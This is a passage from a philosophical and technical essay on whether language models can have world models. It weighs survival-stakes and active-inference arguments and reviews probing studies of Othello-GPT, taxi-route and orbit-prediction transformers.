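A simple example shows how this can work. Suppose half of all doors stick and open on 20% of pushes, while the rest open on 90%. Before the first push, a good predictor gives success a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. If the push fails, the probability that this door sticks rises to

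(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

and the probability that the next push will work falls to about 0.28. A network can learn this rule in training and apply it to new doors with its weights frozen. Zhu makes the general point that past transitions help an agent to identify how an unfamiliar environment works. Chinchilla's results in the text game also relied on this, because nothing in its weights could tell it which feature mattered in a new game. If Sutton meant that unexpected events have no effect on what a language model predicts, he was wrong.

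He has a better argument, based on what he calls the big world hypothesis. The world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, so it has to learn about the particular people and places it meets. In a continual learner, he says, this knowledge would go into the weights. A context window has limited room, and the model loses what is in it when the conversation ends. A frozen network may also cope badly with possibilities its training did not prepare it for, as the learner with only 195 causal structures did.

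Keeping notes can help a model with its loss of memory. Ma and Narayanan define learning from experience as changing one's "internal or external states", so a model that writes its findings to a file and reads them the next day would count as learning. Dupoux and colleagues, by contrast, write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once in use. They propose research on a controller, not yet built, that would decide when a system should learn by watching and when by acting. Their criticism also applies to a chess program that learned only from winning and losing, since it too stops learning if its developers freeze its weights. Frozen weights therefore don't distinguish systems that learn from people from systems that learn from the world.

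Updating the weights after release is risky, because training a network on something new often damages what it already knew. Sutton regards this as a weakness of deep learning in general. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues measured the damage in a language model. After ordinary training on new facts, the model's score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. When they changed only a small part of its memory, chosen for relevance to the new facts, the model learned as much and its score fell by 11%.

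## Whether survival has to be at stake

According to the biological version of premise 2, animals know the world because they have to get things right to survive. An animal that misjudges a jump may die, whereas a robot arm that drops a cup suffers no harm. On this view, a machine with nothing to lose lacks what drives animals to learn. The idea is much older than language models, and Bass's appeal to real consequences in *Reinforcement Learning from World Feedback (RLWF)* is a recent argument related to it.

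### From metabolism to needs

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that metabolism gives an organism needs, so things around it can be good or bad for it. Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), quotes Jonas's summary: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence." An organism constantly replaces the matter in its body and dies if it stops, whereas a stone can last for a million years without doing anything.

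The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the same self-maintenance as a kind of organisation, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell makes the molecules it is made of, including those in the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars and relies on somebody else to repair it.

In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that autopoiesis alone doesn't explain how one state can be worse than another while a cell is still alive, because the cell either keeps producing itself or stops. He added the requirement of adaptivity, which means that the system must register when it is drifting towards the limit of what it can survive and act to reverse the drift. The philosopher Evan Thompson built on this in his account of "sense-making". For example, sugar is food only for something that needs it,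 such as a bacterium swimming towards it, even though the molecule is the same everywhere.

This is a plausible account of where needs come from, but it leaves open how much a creature with needs must know. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, discuss the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. In one experiment, researchers recorded 109 neurons in a worm that was held in place. The neurons' activity still moved through patterns that correspond to seven states of movement, such as crawling forwards, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues count this as a minimal world model but say that it mainly represents the worm's own movements and need not represent its surroundings faithfully. The worm's survival is at stake as much as a lion's is, so survival stakes alone don't guarantee a rich model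 of the world.

### Accuracy, mattering and feeling

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has to find its own charger, and a flat battery would permanently destroy it. Someone might make three different claims about the effect of such a threat. The accuracy claim is that having its survival at stake would improve the robot's model of the house. The mattering claim is that the battery's charge would now matter to the robot itself and not only to its owner. The feeling claim is that only a system with something to lose can feel anything, such as hunger or fear.

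A system can have an accurate model without anything mattering to it. A weather simulator predicts a drought far better than a tree can, but the drought is bad for the tree and not for the simulator. The first conclusion, that language models lack genuine world models, depends only on the claim about accuracy. The claim about mattering may be relevant to premise 5, since some philosophers think words can mean something only to a creature that cares how things turn out.

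Seth's argument about feeling starts from predictive processing, a theory on which perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. The brain perceives a table by guessing what is there, but Seth argues that when it monitors the body, keeping quantities such as blood pressure within safe limits matters more than finding out their exact values. He thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, whereas sights seem to be of objects in space. Even single neurons have to maintain themselves, and some of their firing may serve to stop damaging chemicals from building up. Seth therefore doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from the living matter that does it, and he makes a case that only living things are conscious. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth cites might not be unique to living systems.

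This dispute hardly affects the accuracy claim. Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which he defines by what a system can do, and he accepts that a good enough simulation may count as intelligent. He says only that there might be some forms of intelligence that computers could never simulate well. He also points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts the weather, but this doesn't make the forecast less accurate.

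### Active inference

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, gives the biological argument a mathematical form. An organism has a generative model, which predicts its sensations from their possible causes. The model predicts that the organism will be in the states it needs. *Active inference goes to school* gives the example of a human body temperature of 37°C. If the body is colder than predicted, the person can revise the prediction or make it come true by putting on a coat.

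The theory also covers planning. An agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* breaks down into two parts:

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

Pragmatic value measures how well the expected outcomes match the agent's preferences. Epistemic value measures how much uncertainty the plan should remove.

Suppose a lizard's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. One familiar rock is warm on half of all days, at random. A new rock is either always warm or always cold, and the lizard considers both equally likely. The pragmatic value of either rock is the average logarithm of the preferred probabilities, ½ log 0.9 + ½ log 0.1, or −1.20. Visiting the new rock also reveals which kind it is, an information gain of log 2, or 0.69. The expected free energy is lower for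 the new rock (0.51) than for the familiar one (1.20), so the lizard tries the new one.

The lizard explores because it would learn something. The calculation does not require it to be in danger, and would be the same for a program that preferred green squares to red ones.

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, in *Generating meaning* (2024), nevertheless argue that life makes an important difference. Organisms use their models to control the exchanges with the world that keep them alive, so the models have to capture how actions change sensations. Organisms also keep testing their best models by acting, and Pezzulo and colleagues consider this testing essential to genuine understanding. According to the article's highlights, reprinted in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), this gives organisms "a core understanding and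 a sense of mattering".

The argument combines two conditions, that a system tests its model by acting and that its survival depends on the result. Testing can make a model more accurate, but a robot can do it without risking anything. *Predictive Minds* applies active inference to language models and concludes that they fit the theory except that they lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects. On this reading, a language model needs feedback on its actions but does not need to be mortal. By 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues were themselves unsure which biological features are essential, and they allowed that active and passive learning may lead to similar representations in some domains, such as space.

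### Reward as a return to balance

A way to examine the accuracy claim more precisely is to build physical needs into reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as a reduction in need. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as water or temperature, has a set point h*, its ideal level. The drive D measures how far the actual levels h are from their set points:

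D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D before the outcome − D after it

The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises. If n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is three units short of water but has enough food has a drive of √(3⁴) = 9. Drinking two units lowers the drive to √(1⁴) = 1, so the reward is 8. For an animal only one unit short, the same drink overshoots the set point by one unit, so the drive stays at 1 and the reward is zero.

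Other needs also affect the reward. If the first animal is also two units short of food, its drive falls from √(3⁴ + 2⁴) = 9.85 to √(1⁴ + 2⁴) = 4.12, so the reward for the drink is only 5.73. This agrees with experiments in which one strong need weakens an animal's interest in satisfying another.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising these rewards is equivalent to minimising deviations from the set points, as long as later rewards count for less. Without this discount, an animal could earn just as much by first moving further from a set point. Suppose an animal that lacks only water starts two units short, with a drive of 4. If it returns to the set point at once and stays there, its total reward is 4. If it first becomes five units short, it gets a reward of −21, then 25 when it recovers. The total is again 4, even though the detour might kill it. If each reward counts for 10% less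 than the one before, the detour is worth only −21 + 0.9 × 25 = 1.5, compared with 4 for returning at once.

An agent whose reward is based entirely on bodily need can still learn without a transition model. Keramati and Gutkin's basic learner is model-free. It stores a value for each action and adjusts the value when the reward is better or worse than expected. They also describe a version that predicts outcomes, so their theory works with or without a world model. They cite the good regulator theorem as a reason regulation requires a model, but that theorem doesn't rule out regulators that always do the same thing.

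Even behaviour that looks like foresight may not require such a model. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learned to do the same because warming up after the cue kept its temperature closer to normal than doing nothing did. An agent can learn that one response to a cue works better than another without being able to predict the temperature.

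A later study, *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, uses this approach with the standard reinforcement learning objective, the discounted sum of future rewards. The needs affect learning through the reward, and the rest of the method can stay the same. If this kind of reward produced better world models than an ordinary one, it would have to be because the needs were varied or hard to satisfy.

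### A network that affects its own learning

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) designed a network that could in principle lose its ability to learn through a run of bad decisions. The network classifies handwritten digits, and it can "ingest" a digit to change its learning rate, which controls how much it adjusts its weights after each example. Digits 0 to 4 lower the rate and 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, for example after every hundred digits, the network either ingests the current digit or rejects it. To decide, it simulates training on recent examples at the present rate and at the altered rate, and ingests the digit if the altered rate gives better accuracy.

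The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for instance, every 0 was labelled "nine" and every 9 "zero". Without swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating network. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or about one every hundred digits, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. A network whose rate changed at random gave very erratic results.

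Man and colleagues see this as an advantage of having "skin in the game". The experiment doesn't establish that, because the self-regulating network could also try out learning rates on recent data, which the other two could not. Testing the claim would require a comparison with a network that runs the same trials but has nothing at stake. The fixed-rate network may also have done badly because its rate was too low for such rapid change. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with Adam, a standard method that automatically adjusts the size of each weight's changes.

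The danger to the network is also limited, because in the published pseudocode a digit's effect depends on how the network classifies it. If the network misclassifies a 9 as a 4, it evaluates a lower learning rate, and ingesting the digit does lower the rate. The error can change which option the network evaluates, but the digit's effect always matches the classification. An animal that mistakes a poisonous berry for an edible one can still be poisoned by eating it.

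### Useful perception and true perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues go further than doubting the accuracy claim, arguing that natural selection favours useful perceptions over true ones. Their "fitness beats truth" theorem compares an animal that acts on an estimate of the state of the world with one whose perceptions track only the expected payoff. The second animal almost always does better when payoffs are chosen at random and there are many possible perceptions.

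A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose pools of water have eight levels of salt, all equally common, and drinking from them gives an animal these payoffs:

| Salt level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The animal can taste only two flavours and has to choose between two random pools. If one flavour means low salt (levels 1 to 4) and the other high salt (5 to 8), each has an average payoff of 1.5, so tasting doesn't help. If one flavour instead means levels 3 to 6 and the other means any other level, the averages are 2.5 and 0.5. Three times out of four, at least one pool has the better flavour, so the animal's average payoff rises to 2. The more useful division groups pools with quite different amounts of salt and separates some that are nearly the same.

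The animal might have a second need, such as replacing lost salt, for which saltier water is always better. The useful flavour does not help with this need, because levels 3 to 6 contain the same average amount of salt as the other levels. To meet both needs, the animal must know whether the level is moderate and whether it is high or low. Together, these distinctions divide the pools into levels 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, which is a coarse but accurate scale of saltiness.

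In a related objection, the philosopher Manolo Martínez argued in 2019 that Hoffman's conclusion holds only for agents that rely on a single cue. An agent that must combine several sources of information to find out what is useful does best by first working out how things are. In 2022, Marlene Berke and colleagues used evolutionary simulations to test the effect of having several goals. Their example is a stick, which looks the same whether someone wants it as firewood or as a weapon. As they added independent goals, the difference between useful and accurate perception disappeared.

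These replies are convincing for animals with many different needs, though they guarantee accuracy only about features that matter to some goal. They also fit the repaired good regulator theorem, in which a varied set of tasks forces a system to store information that a single task would not. So varied demands favour accuracy. Survival often imposes such demands, but so does training a language model, since the same network has to continue recipes, court judgments and chess games. Whether text contains enough information to meet those demands accurately is an empirical question.

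### Survival as a goal

Ma and Narayanan treat survival as one difficult, long-lasting goal among others. They think animals needed intelligence because staying alive in a changing world is hard, and that a complex enough goal in a complex enough digital environment could have the same effect. This is a good reply to the accuracy claim, although the worm suggests that staying alive is not always that hard.

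Defenders of the biological view can answer that a programmer's goal belongs to the programmer. Pezzulo and colleagues stress that an organism's signals of success and failure come from its own internal workings, whereas developers impose an AI system's reward from outside. Animals didn't choose their set points either, but hunger reflects damage to the animal itself, while losing points in a game need not reflect any damage to the program. This difference supports the mattering claim, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to learn less about a maze if the prize were points instead of food.

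An animal also cannot learn from its own death. Keramati and Gutkin consider how animals avoid states they cannot survive, such as a body temperature above 45°C, without having experienced them. In their simulation, agents started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit at a time. Every step further away was a punishment, so the agents turned back early. Among 100,000 agents that each took 1,500 steps, none went more than 61 units from the set point. This explains how an animal can avoid dangers that build up gradually, like overheating, but not how it avoids a cliff edge, where no milder punishment comes before the fall.

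Richens and colleagues suggest that the need to succeed at the first attempt, when failure could be fatal, may explain flexible intelligence more simply than unpredictable food supplies or complex social lives do. This is plausible, but needing to succeed the first time does not supply the knowledge to do so. That knowledge has to come from something other than the fatal mistake, such as inherited instincts, milder mistakes or other people. For example, most people who know that death cap mushrooms are deadly have never eaten one. For the most dangerous facts, then, the risk of death is a reason to learn from what others say, which is the opposite of what premise 3 requires.

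### Selection among AI models

Deaths can still shape later generations through natural selection, because the survivors pass on their genes. Animals therefore inherit a good deal that doesn't depend on their own experience. Pezzulo and colleagues report that grid cells, neurons that help an animal track its position, can be active before it has explored anywhere. Developers also select among AI models, keeping those that do well in tests or attract customers and abandoning the rest, which raises the question of whether language models face survival stakes after all.

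This selection provides little information about the world. If developers train 1,024 versions of a model and keep one, their choice conveys at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Evolution, by contrast, has repeated selection over an enormous number of generations. What the developers' choice conveys also depends on whether they judge the versions by world feedback or human feedback.

Selection does even less to show that outcomes matter to a system. Man and colleagues say that in earlier simulations, a designer's fitness function removed the weaker agents without the agents appreciating this. That can't be the only difference between simulated agents and living things, since a bacterium doesn't appreciate natural selection either. But a bacterium has an internal state that worsens as it starves, and it acts to correct that state. A language model about to be replaced by a better version has no comparable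 state to regulate.

An AI agent that had to pay its own way would be a closer case. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that earns money online by selling code and data processing, and they assume that computing power costs it practically nothing. If it had to cover its server bills or shut down, its bank balance would work somewhat like an animal's energy reserves, and it might meet something like Di Paolo's requirement of adaptivity. It still wouldn't produce or repair its own hardware, and if it went bankrupt, somebody could restart it from a saved copy. An otherwise identical agent whose owner paid the bills could make the same sales, see the same results and learn just as much about its customers. Engineers who want accurate world models therefore have little reason to build in a drive for self-preservation, which Man and colleagues acknowledge has risks.

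## World models in language models trained on games, maps and orbits

According to premise 3, learning from what people write or prefer does not supply a world model. Researchers can test this most cleanly in small worlds whose rules they fully know, such as a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system. They train a network to predict the next token in records from that world, as developers pretrain a chatbot on text, and then check what it has learned. During training, the network never acts and gets no reward. A success would therefore show that a network can acquire a world model without learning from the consequences of its own actions. It would not show that ordinary text is good enough, because programs produced most of the records.

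### How probes work and how they mislead

At each layer, a network's activity is a list of numbers, 512 of them in Othello-GPT. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether these numbers encode if square E6 is empty, black or white. She runs the network on many games and records the 512 numbers and the true state of E6 after each move. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each of the three states and picks the state with the largest sum. Training adjusts the weights until the picks match the real board, and the researcher then tests the probe on games it has not seen.

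A successful probe can mislead researchers because the probe may have worked out the board itself. The list of moves determines the board, so if the network merely kept a copy of the moves, a powerful enough probe could compute the board from them. Researchers usually guard against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing its results with those of the same probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing but still passes on some information about the moves.

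The computer scientists Charles Jin and Martin Rinard used a cleverer control in 2023. They trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, then trained probes to find the robot's state in the network's activity as each program ran. Next they changed what the commands meant, for instance by swapping left and right turns, and trained new probes to find the robot's state under the new meanings in the same activity. If the probes were computing the state from the commands entirely by themselves, they should have learned either set of meanings equally well. They did better with the original meanings, so the network must have done some of the computation.

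A probe may also find information that the network never uses, as with the vacuum cleaner's floor plan, so researchers need to change the representation and check whether the network's output changes.

### Othello-GPT and its board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A game record lists only the squares where the players placed discs. One move can change the colour of many earlier discs, so a reader has to follow the whole game to know what the board looks like.

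Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one network on about 140,000 championship Othello games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The network trained on random games chose an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93% for an untrained one. When the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the random training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

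They then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The non-linear probe was itself a small neural network, so it could have computed part of the answer itself. But on the network with random weights, it did little better than the linear probe, so most of the improvement must come from what the trained networks had computed.

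The interventions were more convincing. In the middle of a game, the researchers altered the network's activity until the probe's reading of one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The alteration cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. The network can't have memorised the right moves for an impossible board, so it must be using its representation of the board to find them.

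The linear probes did poorly because they were trained to label discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for black would have to read the same numbers in opposite ways on alternate turns, which it cannot do. With the new labels, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. The researchers could also change a disc's colour by adding a single list of numbers to the network's activity, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc worked even better.

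This largely removes the worry that the probe was computing the board state itself rather than reading it from the model. It also shows that a failed probe is only weak evidence that a model lacks a representation, since the first researchers missed one that was there because they looked for it in the wrong terms. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT, so the representation does not need a deep network.

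Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3% and 6%. Pretraining on ordinary language mostly didn't help and sometimes made the results worse.

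Yuan and Søgaard avoided relying on probes by looking for a linear mapping that would turn one model's internal activity into another's. After mapping, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%. This is weaker evidence of a world model than the earlier work, because two models with the same misconceptions would also match, although Yuan and Søgaard regard it as more direct. The models in this test had also trained on only 20,000 games each. BART and Mistral, the most similar pair, each chose an illegal move about a third of the time after training on that many random games, so they did not share an accurate understanding of the rules.

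### Rules inside the network

Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer of Othello-GPT the represented board and the predicted moves each became correct. From about the thirtieth move, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then few squares are empty, and most of them are likely to be legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet altering the represented board still changed the network's moves late in the game, so the network seems to have more than one way to find a legal move.

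Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a decision tree to each of the neurons that compute moves from the board. Each tree predicts its neuron's activity through a series of questions such as "Is D1 yours?" In one layer, trees with at most four questions in a row accounted for most of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons each respond to a particular pattern, such as an empty square, an opponent's disc and one of the player's own discs in order along a diagonal.

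The researchers tested the rules by switching off the neurons for one pattern. Outside the centre of the board, when that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, the probability fell that far in only 8% of cases. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but in most cases something else in the network kept the move fairly probable.

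A collection of small rules could amount to a world model of Othello, because the game's own rules are small. A move is legal if at least one line of discs fits a certain pattern, so a neuron for each pattern is a reasonable way to check legality. Other neurons are less faithful to the game. Singh and colleagues describe one, found by earlier researchers, which follows the rule that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. This rule doesn't check who owned D4 beforehand. If D4 belonged to the opponent, it could not complete a capture of B4 and C4, and other neurons would have to correct the mistake.

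### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A network can nearly always predict a legal next token with little information about the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and a thousand rows, in which players continue until the board is full. Because columns are rarely full, a program that picks one at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions. Detecting such a program requires testing longer continuations.

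The researchers applied this idea to the network that gives directions in Manhattan. They built a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links, and generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each record gave the origin and destination, then a series of directions such as "north" and "east". One network trained on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

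Here a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. If two taxis bound for the same hotel reach the same corner by different routes, every legal way onwards for one is legal for the other, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations for both. The researchers call this compression. If the taxis are at different corners, some continuation will be legal for one but not the other, and the network should identify which, an ability called distinction. A network "allows" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

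| Test | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction (share of true differences found) | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes with detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |

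The first two rows show the kind of evidence that made Othello-GPT famous, and all three networks look excellent by that standard. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, but it seldom treated two routes to the same state as equivalent.

To create a detour, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one and let it continue. The shortest-route records averaged about 40 tokens, so detours at 1% of turns would affect roughly a third of trips. Since 31% of trips failed, a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected trips fail.

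The low distinction scores are harder to interpret. A network that has learned to give shortest routes should give a low probability to a legal but roundabout one, and the test counts this as not knowing that the route exists. The compression scores are stronger evidence against a world model, because the shortest way to the hotel from a given corner does not depend on how the taxi got there.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the directions from the network trained on random routes. It included streets that ran east but were labelled north-west, and streets that could only exist as flyovers. They then added random errors to correct directions, at the same rate as the network's errors, and drew a map from those. This second map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random mistakes alone did not explain the network's errors.

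The two Othello networks performed differently on the same tests. The one trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board, and it failed immediately after detours. The one trained on random games, which is the most thoroughly studied version of Othello-GPT, did well on both compression and distinction, and played almost perfectly legal games despite detours.

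The researchers also gave seating puzzles to general-purpose language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues specified the whole arrangement, but its compression score was only 21%, meaning that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about what could come next.

### What a network carries over to a new task

In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examine which features of the world a network relies on when it learns something new from a few examples. When several rules fit the same examples, a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some over others. The researchers reason that a network with a world model should favor rules that depend on the state of that world.

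Their simplest world is a line of five positions, which they call a lattice. An agent starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it where it is. The researchers pretrained a network on such sequences and then gave it a new task. They assigned 0 or 1 to each position at random, fine-tuned the network on 100 examples labelled in this way, and recorded what it predicted for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the same pretrained network each time. Two measures summarise the predictions:

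respects state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishes state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

The inputs "right, stay" and "stay, right" both lead to position 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" both lead to position 3. Suppose four sets of labels give position 2 the labels 0, 0, 1, 1 and position 3 the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, respectively. The table shows the four predictions that each of three imaginary learners would make for each input.

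| What the learner relies on | Right, stay | Stay, right | Right, right | Right, right, stay | Respects state | Distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Last token | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Which moves are legal next | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

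The first learner is perfect, but it distinguishes the two positions only half the time because they have the same label in two of the four sets. The second is misled by how a sequence ends. The third can't separate positions 2 and 3, since the agent can move left, move right or stay at either, but it would still predict legal moves perfectly.

In the published scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The researchers tested transformers, the design behind modern language models, and older designs such as the LSTM, which reads one token at a time and updates a memory.

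| Network | Line: respects | Line: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, not pretrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Neither measure means much alone, because a network that always answered 1 would respect every state, and one that answered at random would seem to distinguish them. On the line, pretraining helped the LSTM on both measures. On Othello, pretraining did not help the transformer treat different routes to the same board alike, and it made the transformer more likely to give different boards the same answer. This is striking because the pretrained transformer chose legal moves 99.9% of the time.

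Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks behave like the third learner in the example. They split the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones, and every other network also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board, the incorrect boards often still had exactly the right legal moves.

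Other results from the same study are more favorable to the networks. In one task, the networks had to predict which player had more discs, which depends on the board but not on the legal moves. The pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without pretraining. Pretraining also helped with two other questions about the board. It must therefore have taught the network something reusable about the board, although the network did not use it consistently after 100 examples. The Othello version of the main test was also narrow. It used only openings of up to ten moves, all reorderings of the same moves, so that a network could not score well by detecting which moves had occurred.

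### The false law of gravity

In this study's best-known experiment, the researchers simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers wanted to know whether the transformer had inferred Newton's mechanics from the orbits, as physicists did after Kepler.

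Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force and then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws. One was

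F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

This formula does not contain the distance. A simple method used the true masses, positions and velocities to predict each force from the most similar known cases. From its predictions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the simple method received the masses, whereas the transformer had to infer them from orbits, which hardly reveal the mass of a small planet. A light planet and a heavy one that start at the same place with the same velocity follow almost the same path, although the force on the heavy one is greater. The researchers partly addressed this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which in principle is enough to determine the effect of the masses in that system. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal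 much more about both masses. It also arrived at a wrong law, F ∝ m₁ / eʳ.

The transformer therefore does seem to have failed to learn about force. It did not need force to predict an orbit, and neither did Kepler. The transformer might have a good transition model of where planets go and still lack the quantities needed to answer other questions about them. By the earlier criteria, its world model was accurate but small in scope.

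The researchers also tested the general-purpose language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions in an orbit and ten of 450 force values, and had to predict the rest without being told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. This small test is weak evidence of what current models can do, because all three models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones.

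### How both sets of results can be true

Probes and interventions show that Othello-GPT computes the board and uses it to find legal moves. The fine-tuning test shows that similar networks often don't rely on the board when they learn a new task from a few examples. These findings are compatible because a network's activity also contains other information, including the latest move and which moves are legal. A hundred examples of a new task will usually be consistent with several of these features. Pretraining forces a network to compute the board if that helps predict moves, but it doesn't make the network use the board first when it learns a different task.

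The order of the layers may make this worse. In Othello-GPT, the earlier layers mostly work out the state of the board, and the later ones use it to determine which moves are legal. Fine-tuning attaches a new task to the end of the network, where information about legal moves is most prominent. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the networks confuse, in particular, boards that have the same legal moves.

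The taxi networks differ because their failures appeared in the task they had trained on. A probe could identify the current intersection over 90% of the time, but the researchers did not alter that representation to test whether the networks used it. The network trained on shortest routes may have been like a commuter who has memorised directions and can name each corner along the way, but can still get lost when a road is closed. It had learned what to do at each point of a sensible trip, but its training data included hardly any trips that went wrong.

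For premise 3, the most important comparison is between networks trained on different records. None of them received any feedback from the world, yet the network trained on random routes coped with detours and those trained on sensible routes did not. Othello networks trained on random games and on championship games differed in the same way. There were also more random records, which could explain part of the difference. But variety appears to matter more than quantity, since the taxi network trained on routes with traffic had about ten times as many records as the one trained on shortest routes and did slightly worse with detours.

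Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim. A network trained only on records of random Othello games learned a model of the board and used it, and the model stayed accurate on boards that no game could reach. The network also had to learn how each move changes the board, so it learned something about transitions as well as states, at least within the game.

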